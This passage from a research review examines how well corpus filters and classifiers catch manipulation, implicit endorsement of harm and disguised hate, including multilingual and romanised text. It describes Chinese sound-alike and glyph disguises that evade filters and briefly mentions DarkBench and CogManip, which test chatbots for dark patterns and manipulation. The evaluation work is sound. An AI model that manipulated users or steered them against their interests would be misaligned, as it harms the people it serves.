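Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) built *MentalManip*, the best-known dataset in this area, from film scripts. They used 175 typical phrases and a classifier, trained on dialogues that GPT-4 had flagged and people had checked, to find conversations that might be manipulative. Three students then labelled each conversation, with moderate agreement (Fleiss' kappa of 0.60). The final set has 4,000 dialogues.

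The researchers tested models on the dialogues where all three annotators had agreed:

| Model | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, no examples | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, three examples | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Llama 2 13B, no examples | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Llama 2 13B, trained on MentalManip | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.77 |

About 69 per cent of these dialogues are manipulative, so a program that always answered "yes" would have beaten GPT-4 Turbo's first score. Llama 2 answered "yes" almost every time. GPT-4 Turbo was more selective, but it flagged 312 of the 899 non-manipulative dialogues. Wang and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 tended to mistake general rudeness, such as swearing, for manipulation.

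GPT-4 Turbo also had trouble with gentler methods. When the researchers asked which techniques a speaker was using, it found 86 per cent of the intimidation but only 40 per cent of the "persuasion or seduction", the category nearest to the sales guide. But it found only 26 per cent of the cases in which a speaker made a show of anger, so politeness doesn't explain all of its misses.

Training on existing toxicity data didn't help. After training on ToxiGen, Llama 2 still labeled nearly every dialogue manipulative. RoBERTa, a smaller model, labeled none manipulative after training on hateful comments from the Fox News website. This supports the idea that manipulation is a different kind of harm from the abuse in toxicity datasets. These models are old, and current ones would probably score higher.

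Film characters also manipulate one another more theatrically than most people do. *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025) therefore introduces a dataset of multi-person conversations from reality shows. *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection via Data Augmentation* (2025) presents 5,000 dialogues from web videos, which include the hesitations and interruptions of ordinary speech.

Other tests cover deception by software. *DarkBench* (2025) uses 660 prompts to test 14 chatbots for six kinds of "dark pattern", or design that steers users against their own interests. Another language model judges the replies. *Don't Click That* (2026) has 1,407 samples of web interfaces, 497 of them deceptive, for teaching AI agents to avoid traps such as false urgency on shopping and booking sites. *CogManip* (2026) tests for manipulation by chatbots over several turns of conversation.

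All of these datasets contain acts of manipulation. A shop page with a fake countdown timer would fit in *Don't Click That*, but an article advising shops to install one would not. A corpus filter trained on MentalManip might wrongly flag every play with a scheming character, because the labels record what a character does and not whether the writer approves. A search found no dataset that labels whether a text recommends deceiving, manipulating or exploiting people.

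### Bargaining, persuasion and warnings

Anyone building such a dataset would first have to decide what counts as manipulation. Wang and colleagues define it broadly, as using language to change how someone thinks or feels for the speaker's own benefit. Taken literally, this definition includes an honest job application. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) separates identifying manipulation from judging whether it is wrong, which would let labellers agree that a passage is manipulative even when they disagree about whether it is wrong.

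One useful test is whether the tactic would still work if the other person knew about it. The false deadline fails, because a customer who knew the offer would return on Monday would have no reason to hurry. Honest persuasion usually passes, because a customer can still want a ten-year guarantee while knowing that the seller mentions it to win a sale. Much tough negotiation passes too, since "never name your price first" can work against someone who has read the same book. Bluffing is harder to classify. An experienced buyer expects "this is my final offer" to be untrue, but someone buying a first home may believe it.

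This question doesn't work for exploitation. The seasonal staff may know exactly why they got the unpaid shift and still have to accept it. Tenants may also understand what is happening when a landlord follows a newsletter's advice to answer every repair request by asking for more photographs, "as most people give up by the third". Labellers could instead ask how hard it would be for the other person to refuse or persist, and whether the advice relies on that difficulty. A manager who asks well-paid consultants to work a weekend may be unpleasant, but the consultants can probably say no.

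Warnings can contain nearly the same sentences as the advice they oppose. A charity for abused partners might write:

> He goes quiet for days after a really good week to make you wonder what you did wrong and try harder.

Under Mendu and colleagues' scheme, this page would be Topical and the dating column Toxic if manipulation were added to the list of harms. A lexical scorer would score them about the same. A language model should be able to tell them apart, but some books are harder to classify because they teach dozens of tactics and claim to do so for the reader's protection. It may help to look at whom the practical detail serves, since a script for starting the silence helps the manipulator and advice on recognising it helps the partner.

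Some texts will remain disputed. Qwen3Guard has a "controversial" label for such texts, which would suit a page of negotiating bluffs better than a forced choice between safe and unsafe. However, its developers assigned the label to text that models trained on different proportions of safe and unsafe examples classified differently. The label therefore marks text near the models' boundary between safe and unsafe, which people may not disagree about.

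### How common the advice is

Nobody appears to have measured how much of this kind of text web corpora contain. Mendu and colleagues report percentages for Common Crawl and two filtered corpora, but these cover only their five types of harm and provide no estimate for legal deceit, manipulation or the exploitation of workers.

Ordinary filtering may make articles that recommend manipulation more common relative to pages that deceive people directly. Mendu and colleagues found fewer shopping sites in the two filtered corpora than in Common Crawl, and attributed this to quality filters. Those filters would remove many shop pages with fake countdown timers, but a fluent article recommending the timers would probably stay because it looks much like any other business advice.

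A first estimate would need a random sample of pages, since a search for "manipulation" would mostly find warnings about it. Labellers could record what conduct each page recommends, who it would harm and whether the writer approves. They should also note which country's law they have in mind, because an unpaid shift may be illegal in one country and normal practice in another.

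## Languages other than English and mixed-language text

A filter that catches crude abuse in English may miss the same abuse in another language. *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media* (Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of Perspective API on an English sentence that opened with a common Hindi obscenity in Latin letters. The sentence scored 0.10, but it scored 0.97 with the English equivalent, so any ordinary cut-off would remove only the second version. A filter that misses a language's common swear words is unlikely to catch its euphemisms. Jigsaw has since retrained the model, and later scores may differ.

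### Short lists and local words

The blocklist that Google used to clean C4 exists in 28 languages, but some versions are very short. Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Getting Your Indices in a Row*, counted 403 terms for English, 91 for French, 38 for Arabic, 37 for Esperanto, 31 for Thai and 14 for Filipino. Length is only a rough guide to coverage, since a few common words may account for most of the swearing in a language. Exact matching also works less well in languages such as Turkish, where a noun can take dozens of endings.

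Translating the English list would lengthen the lists in other languages, but mostly with English speakers' insults. In India, "presstitutes" is a slur for journalists and "congi" is a slur for supporters of the Congress party. Neither has an English original to translate, and a person needs to follow Indian politics to recognise "congi".

Ghosh and colleagues found such words by searching 73 million tweets from seven countries, including India, Nigeria and Ghana, for words that were typical of one country and unusually common in tweets that Perspective rated as toxic. They then put each noun or name into 33 template sentences, such as "I am going to the movies with a ...", and recorded how much Perspective's score changed. "Congi" barely changed the score, while "muslim" and "feminist" raised it. Indian raters found the group of words that included "muslim" no more offensive than the group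 that included "congi".

### HateDay

Most research datasets contain an inflated share of hate. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by sampling at random from all tweets posted on 21 September 2022, with 20,000 tweets for each of eight languages and each of four countries where people mostly tweet in English. Three annotators labelled every tweet, and on average only 0.7 per cent were hateful.

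The researchers measured average precision. To compute it, one ranks the tweets by score, notes the precision at each hateful tweet on the way down, and averages the results. If the only two hateful tweets come first and fourth, the precisions are 1/1 and 2/4, and the average is 0.75. A random ranking scores about the same as the share of hateful tweets, so under 1 per cent here. These are the best results for each language in per cent, and the two columns don't always come from the same detector:

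| Language | Existing research datasets | HateDay |
|---|---|---|
| French | 40.1 | 37.7 |
| Spanish | 54.9 | 34.1 |
| German | 64.3 | 19.3 |
| Portuguese | 30.9 | 14.5 |
| Indonesian | 90.2 | 11.1 |
| Arabic | 25.8 | 10.2 |
| English | 58.9 | 10.1 |
| Turkish | 44.6 | 6.5 |

The five European languages average 23.1 on HateDay and the other three average 9.3. But English does no better than Arabic, so the gap is not simply between English and other languages. The same detector also gets a lower average precision where hate is less common. Hateful tweets made up 1.0 per cent of the German sample, 0.4 per cent of the English sample and 0.3 per cent of the Indonesian sample. Differences in how common hate is probably explain part of the variation between languages and much of the fall in scores from research datasets to real tweets.

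Detectors did better in languages and countries where the targets of hate in the research datasets more closely matched the targets on Twitter (a correlation of 0.76). The amount of labelled data didn't explain the differences. Political hate was common in the tweets but scarce in most of the datasets, and detectors missed it disproportionately often. But all of these languages have some labelled data, so the result doesn't show that detectors would do equally well in a language with almost none. HateDay doesn't score veiled hate separately. Its closest evidence is that tweets on which the annotators disagreed were overrepresented among the misses.

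Perspective gave the best result in every language in this comparison except German. Hartmann and colleagues report that it covers 18 languages. When it closes, developers who work in French or Spanish will lose the strongest detector compared here.

### Mixed and romanised text

Many people switch languages within a sentence, and many write Hindi or Arabic in Latin letters because that is quicker on a phone. An Indian version of the neighbour's post about Mill Road might read:

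> Road ab kitna peaceful hai. Bachche phir se bahar khelte hain, aur maachis sirf do rupaye ki hai.

This means "The road is so peaceful now. The children play outside again, and matches cost only two rupees." An English filter would recognise two words, and a Hindi filter trained on the Devanagari script might recognise none. Romanised Hindi also has no fixed spelling, so *bachche* ("children") can appear as *bacche* or *bache*. The hint is no subtler than the English one, but a filter has to handle the variable spelling and the switching between languages before it can interpret the meaning.

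Training on local text can help a lot, as it did with Nigerian tweets. Nigerians mix English with Nigerian Pidgin and other languages, and Ghosh and colleagues found that words typical of the country include *mumu*, Pidgin for a fool. On HateDay's Nigerian sample, a classifier trained on Nigerian tweets scored 30.9, compared with 8.6 for Perspective. Some of that lead may come from the labels, because Tonneau and colleagues based their labelling guidelines partly on those used for that classifier. The sample also contained only about 60 hateful tweets. The Kenyan sample contained 31, and Tonneau and colleagues found no public detector made for Kenya.

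In a corpus pipeline, such text meets another program before any harm filter that works language by language. Language identification guesses which language a page is in, usually from short runs of letters, and gives a confidence score. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025), in *FineWeb2*, explain how they used it to build a web corpus in more than 1,000 languages. If the identifier has no label for a language, its pages either disappear or end up under another language's name. For the rest, the team set a minimum confidence for each language:

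cut-off = max(0.3, min(0.9, median − standard deviation))

The median and standard deviation are calculated from the confidence scores for that language. For Swahili, a cut-off of about 0.3 gave the best models, and even that removed almost 65 per cent of the data. Much of the removed text was presumably noise or another language, but a thread in Sheng, the Nairobi slang that mixes Swahili with English, would probably get a low score too.

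For smaller languages that the identifier often confused with bigger ones, the team also required a page to contain words distinctive of that language. This was too strict for English-based pidgins, which share much of English's vocabulary, so the team kept pages that failed the test if their web address mentioned the language. This exception would keep a news site with "pidgin" in its address but might miss an ordinary forum thread.

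A model can't learn anything harmful from a page removed at this stage, though the corpus also loses a record of how people talk to each other. Mislabelling a page's language is worse for harm filtering because the page stays in the corpus and goes to the wrong filter, or to none. This can affect most of the pages assigned to a language. In *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025), fluent speakers checked random pages in 23 languages, and an estimated 66 to 75 per cent of the pages labelled Bosnian were in another language, mostly Serbian.

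### What multilingual corpora filter out

The only harm filter that Penedo and colleagues describe for FineWeb2 is a list of adult web addresses. *OSCAR*, an older multilingual corpus, already used this approach, with about 3.7 million adult addresses from a collection that schools use to control internet access, according to *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022). There is no reason for a list of pornographic sites to include a village forum where people say they are pleased about a fire.

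HPLT 3.0 has about 30 trillion tokens in nearly 200 languages. Oepen and colleagues say they removed adult content but acknowledge that offensive or harmful text can remain. Fluent speakers inspected the text and marked pornography, garbled or unnatural text, and pages in the wrong language. Pornography was below 2 per cent in most languages. The speakers had no category for hate or praise of violence, so the inspection can't be used to estimate how common either is.

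*Apertus* (2025) describes a family of open language models from Switzerland, with training data in 1,811 languages. The developers used toxicity classifiers for nine of them: English, Chinese, French, German, Italian, Dutch, Polish, Spanish and Portuguese. Languages without a classifier include Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Swahili. In each of the nine languages, the developers removed the 5 per cent of documents with the highest toxicity scores. This assumes that every language has the same share of toxic documents, so it may delete harmless pages in one language and leave harmful pages in another.

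Most of the labels behind these classifiers come from Arnett and colleagues, whose scale has a level for implied bias. The Apertus developers counted any score above zero as toxic, so their classifiers learned from some implicit examples. But the labelled passages come from public-domain archives, where the language is often old. *Common Corpus* (2025) describes Celadon, a classifier trained on 600,000 of the same passages and designed for historical language and scanning errors. A classifier trained on such text may recognise little of the slang on today's forums. The Apertus developers also skipped their toxicity filter on pages already selected for educational value, and politely worded hostility might pass that selection.

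The lack of a filter may matter less for many small languages. In 70 per cent of FineWeb2's 1,868 combinations of language and script, more than half the documents come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. Larger languages without a classifier, such as Hindi and Arabic, have far more ordinary web text, so they could contain more of the kind of post that this filter would miss.

### Sound-alikes in Chinese

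Chinese writers have unusually many ways to disguise words from a filter, because many characters share a pronunciation. For example, the insult 太贱 ("too low") sounds exactly like 肽键 ("peptide bond" in chemistry). In *ToxiCloakCN*, Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2024) replaced about 30 per cent of the characters in 4,582 sentences, half of them offensive, with sound-alikes. In another version, they replaced words with emojis.

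GPT-4o's macro-F1 fell from 0.796 on the original sentences to 0.727 with sound-alikes and 0.754 with emojis. A word list's score fell from 0.300 to 0.003 with sound-alikes. A steep fall was expected, but 0.003 is oddly low, since a list that flagged nothing would still score about 0.33 on a set split evenly between the two classes.

Disguises that people come up with themselves seem to be harder to detect. In *Lost in Pronunciation*, Guo, He and colleagues (2025) collected 500 real comments containing sound-alikes from RedNote, a Chinese social media platform. Half were offensive, and the rest used sound-alikes in play or by mistake. GPT-4o missed 141 of the 250 offensive comments, a recall of 0.44, and wrongly flagged only 6 of the other 250. The best model, o3-mini, had a recall of 0.54 and an F1 of 0.67.

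Some of these comments need two steps to decode. The number 4 (*sì*) sounds like the word for "die" (*sǐ*), so "4万", literally "forty thousand", can stand for "all dead". Models generally had more trouble when writers swapped one Chinese character for another, perhaps because the result can be an ordinary word. Telling GPT-4o to reason step by step increased its misses to 157, while giving it the pronunciation in Latin letters (pinyin) along with the text reduced them to 125. GPT-4o also improved slightly with pinyin in Xiao and colleagues' test, from 0.727 to 0.741, although they had concluded that pinyin doesn't help.

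Another defence is to convert sound-alikes back into listed toxic words before scoring, as *Breaking the Cloak!* (2025) proposes. This recovers only words on the list, and it needs some way to avoid converting "peptide bond" when the text is about chemistry.

### What translation loses

Since the best filters are often in English, a developer might translate every page and score the translation. One of the RedNote comments shows how that can go wrong:

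1. The comment is 这大厦避风了, pronounced *zhè dàshà bì fēng le*. The characters mean "This building is sheltered from the wind."
2. A Chinese reader who finds this remark out of place may say it aloud. With two tones changed, it becomes *zhè dà shǎbī fēng le*, a vulgar way of saying "This idiot has gone crazy." The words for "wind" and "crazy" are both *fēng*.
3. A translation program produces the sentence about the building.
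4. The English filter receives a remark about architecture and weather, and passes it.

The insult depended on how the Chinese words sounded. A literal translation loses that, so no English filter can detect the insult in the translated text. A translator could convey the insult instead, but would first have to recognise the code, which is what the filter was meant to do. GPT-4o failed to recognise it even when given the Chinese text. Its written reasoning included the statement that it had found no offensive content formed by homophones.

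Translation can also hide codes that don't depend on sound. Wei and colleagues give the example of 小仙女 ("little fairy"), once a compliment for a beautiful woman and now often a misogynistic term online. A literal translation conveys only the older meaning. Another example is "txl", the initials of *tóngxìngliàn* ("homosexual"), which a translator may simply copy unchanged.

Translation better preserves hints that depend on facts. The line about cheap matches means much the same in Hindi and English, so a good English model could still infer the suggestion from a translation. For languages without any harm filter, translating text into English and then filtering it would probably be better than nothing, but it would systematically miss puns and local code words.

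### Whether newer models narrow the gap

Tonneau and colleagues tested two small general-purpose language models from 2024 on HateDay, and both did worse than the dedicated detectors. Much stronger multilingual models are now available. *SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 recent ones, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on another kind of Chinese disguise. The writer changes how a character looks, for example by splitting 加 ("add") into its two halves, 力口, or by building it from similar Japanese letters. People could identify 99 per cent of the altered characters when shown them in isolation.

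When characters were disguised, the share of harmful texts that models missed rose by an average of 6.1 percentage points, and by 12.5 points when the researchers altered every character they could. False alarms rose by 4.7 points. Of the decisions that were right on the original text, 75.7 per cent stayed right on the disguised version. Overall accuracy fell by only 5 points because some wrong answers also became right. Warning the models about disguised characters helped by only a point or two.

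The models also made many errors on undisguised text, choosing the right one of four labels about 65 per cent of the time on a smaller, balanced set. Some of those errors may reflect debatable labels, since annotators agreed only modestly (a kappa of 0.33) before they settled their differences. The test shows that models from 2026 still have trouble with disguised Chinese text, but because it has no English counterpart, it can't show whether the gap between Chinese and English performance is smaller than it was for older models.

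A search found no study that compared 2026 models on matched samples of English and other languages, or on implicit endorsement in mixed-language text. Researchers could start by running current models on HateDay's tweets, which are public. To test for veiled hostility, they would also need local annotators to mark which of the hateful tweets depend on a hint or a code word.

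## How much implicit endorsement stays in filtered web corpora

Nobody has counted how much implicit endorsement of harm is left in a web corpus after filtering. Researchers have counted what filters flag and what language models flag afterwards. A fair guess from those figures is that implicit endorsement of hate and violence makes up well under 1 per cent of the pages in a filtered corpus, but the evidence is too thin for a more exact estimate. Even 0.1 per cent of a corpus of four billion documents would be four million documents.

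### What seven filters removed

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran seven filters on the same web text. They took five samples of about 103,000 English documents each from an August 2024 snapshot of Common Crawl. They then found every mention of a person listed in Wikidata and recorded how many of these mentions each filter would remove:

| Filter | Type | Mentions removed |
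|---|---|---|
| C4's list of "bad words" | Blocklist, mostly sexual terms | 1.6–4.2% |
| Hatebase | Blocklist, mostly slurs | 0.4–0.9% |
| Perspective API, cut-off 0.8 | Toxicity classifier | 0.11–0.13% |
| Dolma's fastText classifier | Toxicity classifier | 0.3–0.9% |
| profanity-check | Toxicity classifier | 0.21–0.89% |
| Resemblance to Wikipedia | Quality classifier | 11.2–17.2% |
| Resemblance to OpenWebText | Quality classifier | 33.1–44.6% |

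The ranges cover four groups: Western men, Western women, and men and women from formerly colonised countries or minorities. Each toxicity classifier removed less than 1 per cent for every group.

The classifiers also flagged different sentences. Dolma's flagged 2,649 and profanity-check flagged 2,155, but both flagged only about 950 of the same sentences, a quarter of the combined total. Swapping one for the other would therefore delete mostly different text. A flag also doesn't show that a sentence is harmful. For example, "married to" was one of the five Hatebase entries that matched most often.

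Stranisci and Hardmeier then checked whether the quality classifiers would remove the sentences that the blocklists and toxicity classifiers had flagged. The OpenWebText-based classifier kept 55 per cent of all sentences but 69.3 per cent of the flagged ones. The Wikipedia-based one kept 85 per cent of all sentences and either 90.5 per cent (in the paper's table) or 93.5 per cent (in its text) of the flagged ones. Both classifiers therefore increased the share of flagged sentences. With the OpenWebText classifier, a share of 1 per cent would rise to about 1.26 per cent. These were simple reconstructions of the method used for GPT-3, so newer quality classifiers may behave differently.

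The test didn't count implicit endorsement. It classed a sentence as harmful only if one of the five surface filters had flagged it, so a veiled threat that all five missed counted as clean. The neighbour's post about Mill Road would not have entered the test, because it doesn't name anyone.

### Sentences that four filters passed

A follow-up study, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to counting what gets past filters. The researchers collected 257,210 Common Crawl sentences that had passed four filters: the two blocklists, Dolma's classifier and HateBERT. They then gave these sentences to three guardrails, language models trained to judge whether text is safe.

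The guardrails marked between 3,921 and 10,800 of the sentences (1.5 to 4.2 per cent) as unsafe. More than two thirds of Llama Guard's flags were for privacy or intellectual property, which none of the filters was built to detect. But another guardrail, MD-Judge, placed 2,948 sentences (1.1 per cent) in its category for toxicity and harmful representation, which three of the four filters are meant to cover.

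This figure can't be read as an estimate of implicit endorsement. The sentences came from documents in which the filters had flagged something else, so they were probably worse than average. The guardrails also flagged many sentences that people would keep. Two linguistics students judged 500 sentences, many chosen because the tools disagreed, and would have kept 91.3 per cent of those the guardrails flagged. If the same proportion held for MD-Judge's 2,948, only about 256 would deserve removal, or one sentence in a thousand. It may well not hold, because the 500 were not a random sample.

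The students also had to decide whether to remove a sentence, which is a different question from whether its writer approved of harm. One sentence accused the Democrats of using "the guise of asylum" to bring foreigners into the country for a voter drive. No filter flagged it, but all three guardrails did. A student objected that removing it would lose a political point of view, and the students gave this kind of reason for keeping 54 sentences. Some readers would call the sentence soft hate speech, and a count of implicit endorsement would need a rule for such cases.

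### Counts based on intent

Mendu and colleagues asked a question closer to the right one, because their labels separate pages that promote harm from pages that discuss it. They had GPT-4o label a million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. These are the percentages labelled Toxic, with the Topical totals for comparison:

| Type of harm | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
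| Ideological harm | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Sexual content | 2.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Illegal activities | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Self-inflicted harm | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| All Toxic pages | 4.1 | 2.1 | 3.9 |
| All Topical pages | 3.4 | 6.8 | 10.6 |

Sexual material is much rarer in the filtered corpora C4 and FineWeb than in the raw crawl, but hate and violence are at least as common. The filters may still have removed hateful pages. Quality filters also discard a lot of clutter, so each page that survives makes up a larger share of what is left. When a model is trained on a fixed number of tokens, its exposure to hate and violence depends on their share of the corpus, not the total amount.

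The 0.3 per cent for hate and violence includes any implicit endorsement that GPT-4o recognised, but Mendu and colleagues don't report it separately. The figure could also be too high or too low, because GPT-4o misses some hateful pages and mistakes some news reports for promotion. FineWeb has about 12 times as many Topical pages on hate and violence as Toxic ones, so if GPT-4o mislabelled one in 25 Topical pages as Toxic, these mistakes would account for nearly half of the 0.3 per cent.

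Mendu and colleagues trained HarmFormer, their smaller filter, on 253,000 of GPT-4o's labels. It has 149 million parameters and can process 1,024 tokens at a time. Its recall was 0.88 for sexual content, 0.57 for ideological harm and 0.44 for hate and violence. Those scores treat GPT-4o's labels as correct, so when both models missed an implicit endorsement, HarmFormer's decision counted as correct.

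HarmFormer's misses add to GPT-4o's. GPT-4o found 61 of every 100 pages that the experts considered Toxic for hate or violence. If HarmFormer finds 44 per cent of those 61 and none of the rest, it catches about 27 of the 100. The real figure may be somewhat higher, because HarmFormer could catch a few pages that GPT-4o missed, but a developer who relied on HarmFormer would still keep most of these pages.

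A larger count has a similar gap. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) ran the small safety classifier from Maini and colleagues on 1.15 trillion tokens of Dolma 3, a recent corpus. The classifier gave 4.7 per cent of documents a score of 3 or more out of 5, which the paper treated as harmful. Claude Opus 4.6 then rescored samples of these documents and lowered the score of 85 per cent of those rated 3, the level with most of the flagged text. It judged 61 per cent of those with the top score benign, including safety data sheets and source code. Most of the 4.7 per cent are therefore false alarms, so the similar figure of 3.9 per cent for FineWeb does not mean that the two counts confirm each other.

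All the rescored documents came from the flagged 4.7 per cent, so the check couldn't measure what the classifier had missed, a limitation noted in the paper. A random sample from the other 95.3 per cent would have shown more about implicit text.

Counting each document once can also mislead. Dolma 3 repeats documents between two and seven times according to quality. If a well-written essay that justifies violence scored highly, the model would train on it several times.

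### Filters that examine only suspicious pages

To save computing time, some developers use a cascade, in which a fast filter checks every document and passes only the suspicious ones to a better filter. Even a very good second filter can't catch a page that the first one doesn't pass on.

*Deep Ignorance* describes a cascade for removing text related to biological threats. The researchers used a language model to extract key terms from about 24,000 biology documents. The final list had around 6,000 terms, according to a shorter account of the project. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in the corpus without further review. The rest go to ModernBERT, a neural classifier that takes context into account.

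The researchers applied the full cascade, a blocklist followed by a ModernBERT classifier, to the text for the last phase of training. The blocklist passed 90.64 per cent of documents, which never reached the classifier, and the classifier rejected slightly more than half of the rest. For the main body of training text, the researchers used only the blocklist and deleted every document it caught, 8.42 per cent in total.

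This design makes sense for biology. It is hard to explain how to make a virus spread through the air without using several technical terms, so the blocklist should catch most of the relevant documents. But people can praise an arson attack without technical terms. If a developer used the same design for endorsement of harm, with a list of violent words and slurs, the neighbour's post would pass the first stage and never reach ModernBERT, so replacing ModernBERT with even the best language model would not help.

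The recall of a cascade is the product of two numbers:

R = r₁ × r₂

Let r₁ be the share of harmful documents that the first stage, a blocklist, passes on to the second, and r₂ the share of those that the second stage, a classifier, catches. Suppose the blocklist passes on 95 per cent of openly worded endorsements and 10 per cent of implicit ones, and the classifier catches 90 per cent of either kind. Recall is then r₁r₂, or about 86 per cent for open endorsements and 9 per cent for implicit ones. A perfect classifier would raise recall for implicit endorsements to only 10 per cent.

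Replacing the blocklist with a toxicity score leaves much the same problem. *CuratorKIT* (2026) describes a tool for preparing data for later stages of training. By default, it accepts any text whose highest score on the toxicity classifier Detoxify is below 0.1 and rejects any text above 0.5. Only the texts in between can go to a language model. This limits spending on the language model to texts with borderline scores, but the neighbour's post, which mentions children and a quiet road, would probably score below 0.1 and be accepted without that review.

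Maini and colleagues ran a small classifier and a language model on every document and kept the higher score, so a harmful document survives only if both tools miss it. In a cascade, where the language model checks only what the small classifier flags, a harmful document survives if either tool misses it. If the small classifier catches 20 per cent of implicit endorsements and the language model catches 40 per cent, the higher-score rule catches at least 40 per cent and a cascade catches at most 20. The higher-score rule takes more compute, because the language model has to process the whole corpus.

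Cascades can also make a filter look better than it is. If a developer tests the second stage only on documents that reached it, the test leaves out the coded documents that the first stage missed. An accurate test would include a random sample of all the documents that the first stage let through.

### How filtering changes the mixture

A filter that catches open endorsements more often than implicit ones changes the mixture of harmful text that remains. Suppose that a crawl contains 1,000 explicit and 1,000 implicit endorsements of harm, and that a filter has a recall of 80 per cent on the first kind and 20 per cent on the second:

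| | Explicit | Implicit | Implicit share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Removed | 800 | 200 | 20% |
| After filtering | 200 | 800 | 80% |

The filter halved the total number of endorsements and removed 200 of the implicit ones, but four out of five of those that remain are now implicit.

The same result holds for other starting mixtures if we use odds, the number of implicit endorsements for each explicit one:

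odds after = odds before × (1 − rᵢ) / (1 − rₑ)

Here rᵢ and rₑ are the recalls on implicit and explicit text. With recalls of 20 and 80 per cent, the multiplier is 0.8/0.2 = 4. If one harmful document in ten were implicit before filtering, the odds would rise from 1:9 to 4:9, and the implicit share from 10 to 31 per cent. Improving the filter on explicit text alone makes the shift larger. With 95 per cent recall on explicit text, the original mixture would end up 94 per cent implicit, although the number of implicit documents would still be 800.

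The recalls of 80 and 20 per cent are invented but plausible, since the detectors in SoftHateBench caught an average of 77 per cent of overt hate and 21 per cent of casual posts with disclaimers. However, that benchmark exaggerates the gap, and corpus filters are often much more lenient than its detectors. A filter that caught 30 per cent of explicit endorsements and 5 per cent of implicit ones would multiply the odds that a surviving endorsement is implicit by less than 1.4. The low removal rates that Stranisci and Hardmeier found suggest that many real filters may be this lenient. If so, plenty of open abuse survives too.

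A quota like the 5 per cent in *Apertus* sets in advance how many documents are removed, but the classifier still determines the order of removal. Text that it scores as mild will be among the last removed.

### Using one tool to filter and to grade

Developers usually test how often a trained model produces harmful text. If they test with the same tool that filtered the corpus, as researchers have done with Perspective API, the tool's misses also distort the measured benefit of filtering.

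Take the filter with recalls of 80 and 20 per cent again. Assume, for simplicity, that a model trained on the unfiltered corpus produces 200 harmful outputs in some test, half of them implicit, and that the harmful outputs shrink in step with the harmful training text. Real models don't copy their training data this neatly, but the example shows how the error arises:

| Training corpus | Explicit outputs | Implicit outputs | True total | Outputs the tool flags |
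|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 100 | 100 | 200 | 80 + 20 = 100 |
| Filtered | 20 | 80 | 100 | 16 + 16 = 32 |

Harmful output has fallen by half, but the tool shows a fall of 68 per cent, so the developer will probably overestimate how well the filter worked. The tool flagged half of the first model's harmful outputs but less than a third of the second's, because filtering removed mainly the kind of text that the tool recognises.

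Hartmann and colleagues report that researchers also used Perspective's scores as labels to train other toxicity detectors and methods for making language models less toxic. They then judged the results against Perspective, either directly or through benchmarks it had labelled. A system could therefore score well by copying Perspective's mistakes and lose points for correctly flagging a veiled threat that Perspective missed.

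Replacing Perspective with a language model doesn't remove the circularity if the same model selects the test material and judges the results. Mendu and colleagues used the GPT-4o prompt behind HarmFormer to find pages for HAVOC, a benchmark of 10,376 text openings for language models to complete, and to judge the completions. GPT-4o labelled about 27 per cent of the completions harmful. If it fails to recognise a certain kind of hint, HAVOC will contain few openings that lead to that kind of hint, and the percentage won't count the completions that contain it.

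A second toxicity classifier is a useful check only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Detoxify is a poor check on Dolma's classifier because both were trained on Jigsaw's labelled comments. *IF-GUIDE* (2025), which presents a method for making language models less toxic, added a classifier trained on ToxiGen because Detoxify had learned mostly from explicit examples. When toxicity was measured with the added classifier, filtering toxic text out of the training data lowered the probability of toxic output only from 0.56 to 0.41. Many of ToxiGen's labels are wrong, so this classifier also makes mistakes, but it can detect some of what Detoxify misses.

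### A sampling study that would settle the amount

To measure how much implicit endorsement remains, people would have to read a random sample of pages, including pages that every automatic tool marks as clean. The main obstacle is that implicit endorsement is rare. If 0.2 per cent of pages implicitly endorse harm, a simple random sample would need about 48,000 pages to estimate that share to within a fifth of its value.

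Researchers can get similar precision from fewer pages by dividing the corpus according to how suspicious each page looks. A language model with a broad policy could sort the pages, as long as people also read a random selection from the group it trusts most. With invented results for 20,000 pages from a filtered corpus, the calculation would be:

| Group | Share of corpus | Pages read | Implicit endorsements found | Rate in group | Contribution to total |
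|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 1% | 3,000 | 300 | 10% | 0.10% |
| Doubtful | 9% | 5,000 | 25 | 0.5% | 0.045% |
| Apparently clean | 90% | 12,000 | 6 | 0.05% | 0.045% |
| Whole corpus | 100% | 20,000 | 331 | | 0.19% |

Each group's contribution is its rate multiplied by its share of the corpus. The estimate is 0.19 per cent, plus or minus about 0.04 points. Most of that uncertainty comes from the apparently clean group, where the readers found only six examples, but those six account for almost a quarter of the total. Even if they had found none in the 12,000 pages they read, the group's true rate could have been as high as 0.025 per cent, which is 900,000 documents in a corpus of four billion.

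The labelling would need as much care as the sampling. Three people should read each page, with as much of its context as can be recovered, and label both its literal stance and the stance they infer. At three minutes per reading, reading 20,000 pages three times would take 3,000 hours, which an organisation that can train a large model can afford.

The readers will miss some hints too. The researchers could estimate how many by mixing in pages whose hidden meaning they already know, such as forum posts that a former member has explained. If the readers recognised 70 per cent of these, the estimate of 0.19 per cent would rise to about 0.27 per cent. The correction is rough, because the known hints may be easier or harder to recognise than the ones in the corpus.

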